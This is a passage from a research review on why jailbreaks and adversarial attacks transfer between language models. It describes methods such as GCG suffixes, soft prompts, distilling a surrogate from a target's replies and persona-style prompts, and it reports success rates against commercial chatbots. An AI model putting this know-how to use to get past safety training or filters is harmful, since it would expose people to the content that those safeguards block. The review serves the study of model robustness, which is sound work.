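In small artificial tasks, the researchers could calculate the best attack from the feature directions. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search pointed almost the same way, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. Correlations in the training data influenced how each network arranged its features. As two networks' arrangements became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted patterns in attacks on more realistic image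 classifiers, but the transfer figures come only from the artificial tasks.

Stevinson's team describes superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise calls it one of possibly several causes. Its experiments could control the amount of superposition only in toy models, so the evidence for full-sized networks is less direct.

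### Changing the input or the representation

The attacks described so far change the input. Gupta and colleagues compared these with attacks that change a model's internal representation. They wanted to explain why text jailbreaks had transferred between language models, while two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both images and text. They hypothesized that attacks on the input can transfer, but that attacks on a model's representation transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

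Their proof uses a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and multiplies it by a list of weights w to get the output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The second network's output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), the same as the first network's for every input x. This includes altered inputs, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

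Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by

w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two changes are equal for every possible δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which an arbitrary matrix will not satisfy.

In an invented example, two networks each represent the same input as two numbers. The first network has the representation (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second stores the same numbers in the opposite order, with representation (4, 3) and weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. An attack that adds (1, 0) to the representation raises the first network's output to 4. The same attack changes the second network's representation to (5, 3), but the output is still 3 because the number that changed has a weight of zero.

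To see what would happen typically, Gupta's group let Q be a random rotation or reflection and calculated the transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first. For the most effective attack of a given size, R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

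√(2 / πH)

With H = 4,096, as in several of the language models tested, this is about 0.012. An attack that moves the first network's output by 100 would move the second's by about 1.2 on average, in the wrong direction half the time. The two-model example at the start of this section gives the same result if the signs are random, because two random lists of 4,096 signs typically agree in about 50.6% or 49.4% of places.

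By the paper's formula, the average size of the effect falls only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. The paper describes the size itself as falling exponentially, but only the chance of strong transfer does. For H = 4,096, the paper's bound puts the chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, at less than three in a billion.

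This result is compatible with Stevinson's. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the interference between features and the best attack on the input also stay the same. An attack on the representation depends on the directions themselves as well as the angles between them.

### Gupta's experiments

The paper lists four settings. The one labeled "kernel regression" is the proof above, which also applies to kernel regressors, a type of statistical model. The other three involve trained networks.

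In the first of these, the researchers trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random numbers used in training. They then used between one and seven of the networks as surrogates to build universal alterations that pushed 20 pictures of one category towards another chosen category. Alterations to the pictures themselves worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. Alterations to an internal layer worked on the surrogates but hardly at all on the others, except that attacks on the earliest layer tested occasionally transferred to some extent, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

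Adding more surrogates did not seem to help, unlike in earlier experiments by Dong and Liu, which combined different network designs and altered only the input. Averaging over more networks may do little to improve an attack on representations if the networks have no direction in common.

For language models, the researchers attacked the representation with soft prompts. They tested eight models in three groups. The models in each group used vectors of the same length, so a soft prompt built on one would fit the others. Each soft prompt contained 80 vectors, and the researchers repeated the optimisation five times per model. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how helpfully they answered harmful requests. The soft prompts had almost no effect on other models. Their strength on the model they were built on also varied a good deal between runs, which the researchers say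 limits what they can conclude.

The group then tested models whose representations should be aligned. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other copies as on the one they were built on. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for every pair of these copies, compared with below 0.05 for models developed independently.

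A second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the related copies, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares how a model's representations of different texts relate to one another, so unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't change when all the representations are rotated together. The results therefore fit the proof that two models can organise information in the same way and still not respond to the same soft prompt.

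The last setting used 16 vision-language models from a research collection called Prismatic. Each connects an image encoder to a language model through a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The researchers optimised a text suffix on two models at a time with GCG, the method from the previous section, then tried it on the other 14. Even for a single suffix, success ranged from 0 to 100% across the 14 models. Suffixes tended to work better on models built on the same family of language model as those they were optimised on, and the choice of image encoder made little or no difference.

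The models received no images in this test, so it measured only text transfer between their underlying language models, which came from only a few families. It shows that text attacks can transfer between these systems, but it doesn't provide a typical success rate for unrelated models.

Finally, the researchers altered the projector's output vectors, optimising them against the language model alone. These attacks did transfer, even though no two vision-language models they compared had similar image representations at that point. When the models shared a language model, their representations became similar again by the last layer, and the researchers attribute the transfer to this. This explanation makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a prediction would have to specify in advance which layer's similarity matters. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across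 Modalities*, calls alignment "the deciding mechanism", a stronger claim than the original, which described it as one sufficient condition.

### When the models are not identical

The proof assumes two networks that give exactly the same output for every input, so perfect transfer of input attacks follows immediately. Real models don't compute identical functions. Suppose the surrogate computes f(x) and the target computes f(x) + h(x), where h is the difference between them. A change δ to the input that shifts the surrogate's output by Δ shifts the target's by

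Δ + h(x + δ) − h(x)

If the difference between the surrogate and the target stays about the same when the attack changes the input, nearly all of the attack's effect on the surrogate carries over to the target. If the attack exploits a quirk of the surrogate, the change in that difference cancels much of the effect. An optimiser with access only to the surrogate cannot distinguish these cases, so its attacks can overfit to the surrogate.

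Good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't determine how h behaves on altered ones. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate must both be right on at least 90% of the test pictures, but they could still respond differently to pictures an attacker has changed. Tramèr's pictures with the clue in the centre are an extreme case, because both models could be fooled and the attacks on the input still didn't transfer. Gupta's proof explains why attacks on representations usually fail to transfer, but explaining why a particular attack on the input does transfer still requires the older theories about what models learn in common.

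Random rotation is also a simplifying assumption. Gupta and colleagues say that real networks may differ in other ways, for instance because they started from different weights or saw the training data in a different order. The figure of 0.012 is therefore the mathematical model's prediction for completely unaligned representations, not a measurement from real networks.

Attackers can still benefit from using representations when they design an attack. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich (2019) altered pictures to disturb an internal layer of the surrogate. On measures of targeted success, these attacks transferred more than 30% better than earlier ones. The attacker used the surrogate's representation to choose the alteration but applied the alteration to the picture, so each target converted the altered picture into its own representation.

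Something similar seems to happen with text. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes tended to transfer more often when they moved a model's internal activations further away from the "refusal direction", a direction associated with declining a request. Two models can represent refusal in different directions and still be vulnerable to the same suffix, as long as it has a similar effect on each model's activations.

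How often an attack transfers depends on the pair of models. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites work in which the similarity between two models' representations predicted jailbreak transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between programs that detect faked images was strongly associated with shared pretraining. It also warns that a low transfer rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

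## How unrelated are the models that fall to the same attack?

Models built by different companies can still have a good deal in common, though researchers often call them unrelated. Nearly all current chatbots use the same general network design, the transformer. Their developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse requests. Some developers also train on replies from another company's model. The most closely related models start from the same weights, as Vicuna and Guanaco both did with LLaMA's.

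These links have different consequences for an attacker. If transfer depended on shared weights, an attack would work on the surrogate's close relatives and few other models. If it came from shared text, an attack might work on almost any model. If it came from copied replies, an attack would mainly work on the model that supplied them. If it came from shared safety training, transfer could end when a developer adopted a different method.

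The effect of common descent is the easiest to find. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned (trained further) from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A simple classifier, given only the original model's representation of a jailbreak, predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned descendant. The classifier had been trained only on results from other descendants.

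### Vicuna and ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations might explain why their suffixes worked so much better on GPT models than on others. Suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked on about a third of requests to the GPT models but on almost none of those to the Claude models. This pattern fits the explanation, since a model that learns to imitate ChatGPT could plausibly acquire some of its weaknesses too.

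Training on ChatGPT conversations doesn't obviously explain why the same suffixes worked almost as well on Google's PaLM 2 as on the GPT models. However, PaLM 2 had eight chances to comply with each request, so the share of its individual replies that complied could have been as low as 4%, which would be closer to Claude's rate.

The low success rates on Claude also have more than one possible cause. Claude 2 resisted all the suffixes almost completely, so it may have been a harder target. That doesn't explain the result for Claude Instant, because the suffix built on both Vicuna and Guanaco often worked on it.

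A better test would keep the base model the same and change whose replies it learns from. Zou and colleagues did part of this. Among the surrogates they compared, LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs produced the suffixes that succeeded most often, on average, against a group of black-box models. This suggests the source of the replies matters, but an average over several targets doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude in particular. If they improved equally on every target, Claude's replies may have made LLaMA a better surrogate in general.

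Researchers could test Zou's explanation by training one copy of a base model on ChatGPT's replies and another on Claude's, then trying each copy's suffixes on both companies' models. If the explanation is right, each copy's suffixes should work best on the model it imitated. If it made no difference which model a copy had imitated, that would count against the explanation.

### Measuring similarity with harmless prompts

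Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied the question in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight chat models whose internals they could inspect. The models came from three families, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The final version of the study appeared as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026).

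Two models' representations can't be compared number by number, because they may have different lengths and arrange the same information differently. The team instead compared which prompts each model treats as similar:

1. Run 10,000 harmless instructions through a model and record its representation of the last token of each, about 80% of the way through the layers.
2. For each instruction, list the 100 others with the closest representations.
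3. Do the same for the second model and measure how far the two sets of lists agree.

If G and G′ are the two models' sets of links between neighbouring instructions, the similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. Suppose the two models' lists for an instruction about baking bread share 50 entries. Together the lists contain 150 different instructions, so the score for that instruction is 50/150, or about 0.33. Two random lists would share about one entry and score about 0.005.

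Pairs of models in the study scored between roughly 0.15 and 0.6. Even at 0.15, two models share about 26 of each instruction's 100 neighbours on average, so by this measure no two models were unrelated, even when different companies built them. But some agreement is unavoidable, because any competent model should place two questions about baking close together.

Like CKA, this score ignores rotation, so two models can score high without having the aligned representations that Gupta and colleagues found necessary for soft prompts to transfer. Angell's team tested only text attacks, which don't require that alignment.

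The layer 80% of the way through was chosen because it predicted transfer best. Choosing it after seeing the results probably makes similarity look like a somewhat better predictor of transfer than it would be on new models.

### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Angell and colleagues then calculated two quantities for each input:

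- strength = the average of the ten scores
- success = the highest of the ten scores

If one reply scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. The study counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, so this one would count. The results are therefore not one-shot rates, and the difference can be large. For nearly one input in five, the ten replies ranged from 0 to 1.

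The researchers then tested whether a jailbreak's strength on the source model, where the attacker would develop it, predicted its success on the target. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. Guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two jailbreaks that work on the target had strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 on the source, and two that fail had strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, the working jailbreak was stronger on the source in three, so the AUROC is 0.75.

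Across model pairs, the AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9. It was generally higher for more similar models, and no highly similar pair had a low value. Only some dissimilar pairs had high values. An attacker whose surrogate closely resembles the target can therefore expect a jailbreak's strength to predict whether it transfers, but if the models are dissimilar, strength may or may not predict transfer.

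An AUROC can be high even when the transfer rate is low. A target can have an AUROC of 0.9 even if only 1% of the jailbreaks work on it, provided that those few were among the strongest on the source.

The trend was much clearer when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. The team connects this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that models trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on similar representations. If so, models from competing companies would become more alike as they improved. But the evidence from this study is limited, because only six of the 20 models had at least 14 billion parameters, which makes 15 pairs, and three of those six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

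In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families. They may also have learned from the same data or from one another, and their developers probably trained them to refuse in similar ways. Any of these could make attacks transfer between them.

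### Making two models more alike

To separate the effect of similarity from that of family background, the researchers used distillation to change how similar two models were. They trained a model from one family, the student, to imitate the replies of a model from another, the teacher. The teacher answered about 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, the researchers also included 5,120 refusals that the student had written before distillation.

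Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs and then levelled off. For Qwen 14B and Gemma 27B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 neighbours, up from about 44.

The first test used the existing StrongREJECT jailbreaks. At successive points in the student's training, the researchers selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. The average rose for all three pairs, whichever cut-off they used for "strong". Since neither the teacher nor the pool of jailbreaks had changed, success on the student had become a better predictor of success on the teacher.

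The second test was closer to a real attack. The researchers used Zou and colleagues' GCG method to optimise new suffixes on the student before and after distillation. The suffixes optimised after distillation worked better on the teacher in every comparison, although the scores varied greatly between pairs.

| Student | Teacher | Increase in similarity | Highest average score of new suffixes on the teacher (approximate) |
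|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | Gemma 2, 27B | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The pair whose similarity increased most had the lowest scores, so the teacher's own resistance evidently matters a great deal. The low scores for two of the pairs also fit Lin and colleagues' argument that optimised suffixes overfit to their surrogate, a problem that distillation reduced but did not remove.

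This experiment supports a causal claim better than the comparison of 20 models does. Distillation changed only the student, by training it on new data that came mostly from the teacher's harmless replies. The teacher, the student's architecture and the student's original training text stayed the same, so none of them can explain the increase in transfer.

It is less certain that similar representations caused the effect. Training on the replies also changed the student's style and may have changed how readily it refused, which would affect which jailbreaks counted as strong. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training. The team attributes this to measuring similarity at a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

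The 2025 paper compares each distilled student with the same student before training, but not with a student trained for equally long on a third model's replies. If jailbreaks from such a student transferred to the original teacher just as well, fine-tuning itself might explain the transfer. The researchers tried distillation within a family and found that it hardly changed similarity, but they don't report whether it changed transfer.

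The team also acknowledges that the experiment covered only three pairs of models, each trained in one way and for a single pass through the data, and used only one method of optimising new attacks.

### What this means for closed models

All three teachers were open-weight models, so the study doesn't show that the procedure works on a commercial chatbot. Commercial services may also screen requests and replies with separate programs, and imitating the chatbot's harmless replies would not necessarily help an attacker get past this screening. Angell and colleagues recommend this kind of external safeguard.

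An attacker also couldn't use the similarity score to choose a surrogate for a closed model, because calculating it requires the internal activations of both models. They could still train a surrogate on replies collected through the API, as the researchers did with their teacher models. None of the 52,000 queries would look like an attack. But the resulting attack, like Papernot's, would not be strictly one-shot, because the attacker would have used the target's earlier replies to build the surrogate.

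Vicuna is the closest thing to a test on a closed model, because its developers had in effect distilled ChatGPT before Zou and colleagues used it as a surrogate. The later experiments make the group's explanation more plausible by showing that imitation can increase transfer between other pairs of models, but they can't show how much of the attack's success on GPT-3.5 came from Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT.

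### Personas and ciphers

Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. The final version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Persona-style jailbreaks put the request in ordinary language, for example as part of a role or a professional setting, while ciphers disguise its letters. The researchers argue that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

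At least part of the difference may have simpler explanations. A cipher can work only if the model can read it. In his talk, Angell described a model that misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave a harmless, useless answer, which the scoring would count as a failed jailbreak even though the model never refused. He also said that persona-style attacks were probably the most successful kind in general. Stronger jailbreaks tend to transfer better, so persona-style attacks could have an advantage whether or not they make more use of shared representations.

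### Shared flaws in safety training

Attacks may also transfer because companies use similar methods to train their models to refuse, and so leave the same gaps. For instance, if few of the training examples contain harmful requests disguised as fiction, several models might fail to recognise such requests, even if they represent language quite differently.

A listener at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would have nearly identical representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training, yet would answer harmful requests before it and refuse them after. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for measuring similarity, so finding a correlation with them makes the result stronger. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but two models can still score as very similar on harmless prompts and differ in what they refuse.

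The distillation experiment is the best evidence that safety training isn't the whole explanation. The teachers' replies were all to harmless instructions and the refusals were the students' own, so the students learned nothing directly from their teachers about which requests to refuse, yet transfer still increased. Safety training may still have contributed, because a teacher's replies to harmless instructions could carry traces of it, such as a habit of adding warnings.

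The two explanations can also both be true. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a direction in a model's activations from one type of jailbreak and used it to make other, quite different types less effective. They also found that successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's perception of a request as harmful. They studied several attacks on one model rather than transfer between models, but their results suggest how transfer might happen. If two models use similar features to recognise harm, wording that hides those features from one may also hide them from the other. Similar refusal training would leave both models relying on those features.

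Transfer between a model and its fine-tuned descendants can't show whether shared representations or shared safety training is responsible, because the descendants inherit both. *One Leak Away* found the information that predicted transfer mainly in the original model's deeper layers, and hypothesizes that transferable jailbreaks push representations away from the regions connected with safety. That would involve both explanations.

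Researchers could test whether jailbreaks transfer because models share representations or because they had similar safety training. They could give the same safety training to base models from different families, and different safety training to copies of one base model. If jailbreaks transferred mainly between the copies, shared representations would be the better explanation. If they transferred mainly between the models with the same safety training, developers might be able to reduce transfer by changing how they teach refusals.

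## How often do optimised text attacks transfer to current language models?

Zou and colleagues' (2023) results suggested that a suffix optimised on small open-weight models would often work on commercial chatbots. Meade and colleagues (2024) disputed that such attacks transfer reliably. Other researchers have since rerun GCG, the method Zou and colleagues used, as a baseline for their own attacks, and its suffixes have mostly transferred badly.

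Xu and colleagues, who developed TAO-Attack, used GCG to build one suffix on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5. It worked on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and none to GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2 Flash. In 2023, the better of Zou's two Vicuna suffixes had worked on about a third of requests to each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rate for GPT-3.5 was similar in both tests, so the drop on GPT-4 is probably due more to changes in the model than to how the two teams ran GCG.

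In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) also ran GCG on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, with 15 seconds of computing time per request. The prompts worked on Mistral 7B 22.69% of the time and on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna 2.88% of the time. But with no attack, Mistral 7B answered 21.15% of the same requests and the larger Vicuna answered 1.92%, so the attack added only 1.54 and 0.96 percentage points. Although this was a weak version of GCG (Zou's group ran each search for 500 rounds and used up to four surrogates), the results show why transfer rates need a no-attack baseline.

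### How the newer attacks were tested

Newer attacks have transferred better, at least in tests by their own developers. Lian's group and Xu's group each proposed one, and *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a third on the widest range of commercial models. The tests differ in almost everything that affects the result.

| | Lian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
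|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B or Guanaco 7B | Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Targets | The other three of those models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2 Flash | 36 open-weight and nine closed models |
| Requests | AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests | A subset of AdvBench, probably 50 requests | 169, each with its own mix of risk, subject area and attack type |
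| Attack | Built separately for each request | One suffix for all requests | Built separately for each request, in two versions |
| Judge | The protocol of an earlier attack, BEAST | A list of refusal phrases, then GPT-4 Turbo, then a person | A language model that scores how unsafe a reply is, with a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Submissions per request | One or more | One | One for each version |

The entry for Lian's group is "one or more" because the search can return several successful prompts for one request, and the transfer rate would then depend on how many the attacker sends.

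### Fluent prompts

Lian and colleagues build a prompt that reads like ordinary text, unlike GCG's suffixes, which usually look like gibberish. Their search adds one token at a time and keeps only tokens to which the surrogate assigns a reasonably high probability at that point. It also accepts any reply that fulfils the harmful request, while GCG aims for a reply with one fixed opening.

The researchers measured fluency with perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

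exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. On the smaller Vicuna, the average perplexity was 27 for the plain requests, 24 for the new attack's prompts and 753 for GCG's prompts.

With 15 seconds of computing per request, prompts built on the smaller Vicuna model worked on the larger one 84.42% of the time. Prompts built on Mistral 7B worked on the larger Vicuna model 95.38% of the time, so the attack did not need a surrogate from the same family. The rates of over 99% on Guanaco are little evidence of transfer, because Guanaco answered 97.31% of the requests with no attack.

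Lian and colleagues credit the transfer to aiming at a meaning instead of an exact text. Fluency could also explain it. Of the four methods they compared, those whose prompts had lower perplexity on the smaller Vicuna worked more often on the larger one. GCG's prompts had the highest perplexity and worked 2.88% of the time, followed by BEAST's at 15.77% and AutoDAN's at 28.46%. A fluency effect would fit the previous section's finding that role-play in ordinary language transferred far more often than ciphers did. However, the new attack was also the strongest on the surrogate and GCG the weakest, and stronger jailbreaks tend to transfer better anyway.

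All four models in this test dated from 2023 and were already old when the study appeared. The attack was less effective on a newer model, even when the researchers searched on it directly. It succeeded on 45% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% for both Vicuna models, although a longer search raised the rate for Llama above 80%. High transfer rates between 2023 models are therefore a poor guide to how well the same attack would work on a current chatbot.

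### One suffix on GPT and Gemini models

Xu and colleagues tested their attack, TAO-Attack, on commercial models. It is designed to prevent replies that begin by agreeing and then refuse or turn harmless. The search first penalises refusals that follow the desired opening. Once the surrogate reliably produces that opening, the search penalises the harmless continuation the surrogate has just produced, which pushes the suffix towards a different reply.

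They built one suffix on Vicuna using 25 requests, then sent it unchanged with every request in their test set. They set the randomness of the targets to zero. The result is close to a true one-shot rate:

| Target | GCG | TAO-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | 4% |

Every success rate in the comparison is an even percentage, as it would be with a test set of 50 requests. If the set was that size, the suffix worked on four requests to GPT-4 Turbo and two to Gemini 2 Flash, and it beat GCG on Gemini 1.5 Flash by one request. The test set also included the 25 requests used to build the suffix, so the 82% for GPT-3.5 Turbo partly reflects success on requests the researchers had tuned the suffix for, though they never tuned it on that model.

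GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest and weakest of the four targets. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may again have helped the suffix transfer, but a suffix from any surrogate might have worked against an old model with weak safety training.

None of the four targets was current when the paper appeared in 2026. Xu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to write requests for another experiment, but did not include it among the targets.

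They also tried the suffix on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they had protected with SCANS, a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations. The suffix cut the protected model's refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 94% to zero. This transfer was between closely related models, since Vicuna 1.5 and the Llama 2 chat model both started from Llama 2's pretrained weights. The test also detected refusals only by checking for set phrases, so a rambling or harmless answer would have counted in the attack's favour.

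### Newer commercial models

Wu and colleagues tested more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also started differently, with prompts that were already jailbreaks before optimisation. A language model trained to write such prompts fitted each one to a given type of attack, such as placing the request inside a fictional scenario.

The researchers then optimised part of each prompt on Qwen2.5 14B. They adjusted the tokens' embeddings and afterwards replaced each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token. This replacement lowered the average success rate on the surrogate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

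Each prompt had two versions. If L is the attack's score on the surrogate and ‖∇L‖ is the size of its gradient, the search maximised

L ± λ · ε · ‖∇L‖

where λ and ε are fixed positive numbers. With the minus sign, the search prefers prompts whose score hardly changes when the prompt changes slightly. With the plus sign, it prefers prompts whose score changes sharply. The paper calls these the High-Value and Safety-Sensitivity versions, and "stable" and "sensitive" will do here. The researchers sent each version once, with the randomness set to zero.

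| Target | Stable version | Sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% |

The attacks succeeded least often against the Claude models, more often against the GPT models, and most often against the Gemini models. Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 more so than the older GPT-4.1. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were out of date by 2026, and all three companies had released successors to the other models tested by the time the paper appeared.

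These rates are much higher than TAO-Attack's on GPT-4 Turbo, but the tests differed, so the gap doesn't mean the newer models are easier to attack. Xu's group had a person confirm every success, and their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo excluded vague or minimal answers. Wu's group relied on an automatic score. Some of the requests Wu's group used also seem to have been milder, as the paper's examples include one about tax planning and a satire about social status.

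A larger problem is that Wu and colleagues report how often the prompts worked before optimisation for the open-weight targets, but not for the closed models. Among the open-weight targets, the improvement varied widely. On OpenChat 3.6, the starting prompts worked 10.2% of the time and the transferred ones 67.7%, averaged over the two versions. On the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the rates were 23.8% and 24.0%. Some of the success on Claude, GPT and Gemini models may therefore come from the original jailbreaks, and optimising them on Qwen may have added little.

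With 169 prompts, a rate near 20% has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points in each direction, so small differences between targets, and therefore the order of the three Claude models, could be due to chance.

Ten of the 36 open-weight targets were Qwen models, like the surrogate. Their average transfer rate was 47.6%, compared with 46.1% for the other 26. Judging by these averages, sharing a developer with the surrogate made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the evidence in the previous section that similar models are more likely to fall to the same attacks. The two results could both hold if much of the attacks' success came from the starting jailbreaks, which were not produced by optimisation on the surrogate.

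### Why attacks fail to transfer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an attack that works on its surrogate fails on other models. One is that the target model's attention shifts back to the harmful words in the request. In Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 example, the suffix had much less influence on the larger model, which responded mostly to the request itself.

Another proposed reason is overfitting, which would explain why the attack is so fragile. It is compatible with Lin's account of what happens inside the target, because a suffix tuned to one model's quirks would lose its power to distract another model.

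Wu and colleagues' results hint at overfitting. The stable prompts worked 71.6% of the time on the surrogate, compared with 48.4% for the sensitive ones, but the sensitive prompts did better on every other model. Both versions were tested on the same targets with the same safeguards, so the difference must come from the prompts. The researchers suggest that the prompts that scored highest on the surrogate may have been too specific to it.

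The result is still strange, because prompts that are fragile on the surrogate might be expected to transfer worse. On the surrogate, the largest of the small random changes tested flipped the judge's verdict 39.3% of the time for the sensitive prompts, compared with 12.5% for the stable ones. Wu and colleagues did not test what caused the result.

The separate programs that commercial services use to screen requests and replies could also be stopping attacks. Lian and colleagues tested one simple filter, which rejects text with high perplexity, by switching it on while keeping the model and the attack the same. GCG's success rate on the smaller Vicuna fell from 43.85% to 0.96%, while their own attack's rate stayed at about 96%. A filter like this could explain why gibberish suffixes fail on a commercial service, but not why fluent prompts fail. The experiment does not show which services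 use one.

A model can evidently have a low transfer rate without filters. Downloaded models come without their developers' online filters, yet eight of the 36 open-weight targets in Wu's test had an average rate no higher than GPT-4o's. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had a rate of 24.0%, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's.

A fourth possibility is that the target is hard to attack by such methods, even directly. Researchers can check this for an open-weight model by building the attack on the target itself, as Wu and colleagues did for all their open-weight targets. The same Llama 3.2 model was vulnerable, but mostly to prompts built directly on it. Those prompts worked 65.0% of the time in the stable version and 50.6% in the sensitive version, compared with 18.8% and 29.2% for prompts transferred from Qwen.

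The check's weakness is that it assumes an attack built on the target is about the best available. On 18 of the 36 open-weight models, the sensitive prompts from Qwen worked better than both versions built on the target. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 64.6% of the transferred prompts succeeded, compared with at most 26.4% of those built on it. In Lian's results, prompts from Mistral 7B also worked better on the larger Vicuna than prompts built on that Vicuna in the same time. Fifteen seconds may allow more search steps on a smaller model. Wu's searches all ran for the same number of steps, so speed does not explain Wu's result. A low success rate for a direct attack can therefore mean that the search went badly, even when other attacks would work on the model.

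Outsiders cannot build an attack on a closed model's weights or switch off its filters, so Wu and colleagues treat filtering, model size and differences in safety training as hypotheses for why Claude's rates are low. The company that runs the model could distinguish between these hypotheses by sending it the same transferred prompts with and without its filters, and comparing the results with those of an attack built directly on the weights.

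### How the number of attempts changes the rate

As the first section showed for 20 attempts, the success rate climbs quickly with the number of chances the attacker gets. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 20% and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attack always works on the same fifth of requests and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 20% even after five attempts. Sending identical text again would also usually produce the same reply when the randomness is set to zero, as it was in the tests by Xu's and Wu's groups. The figure of 67% applies only if the attempts are independent, for instance because the attacker has five quite different prompts.

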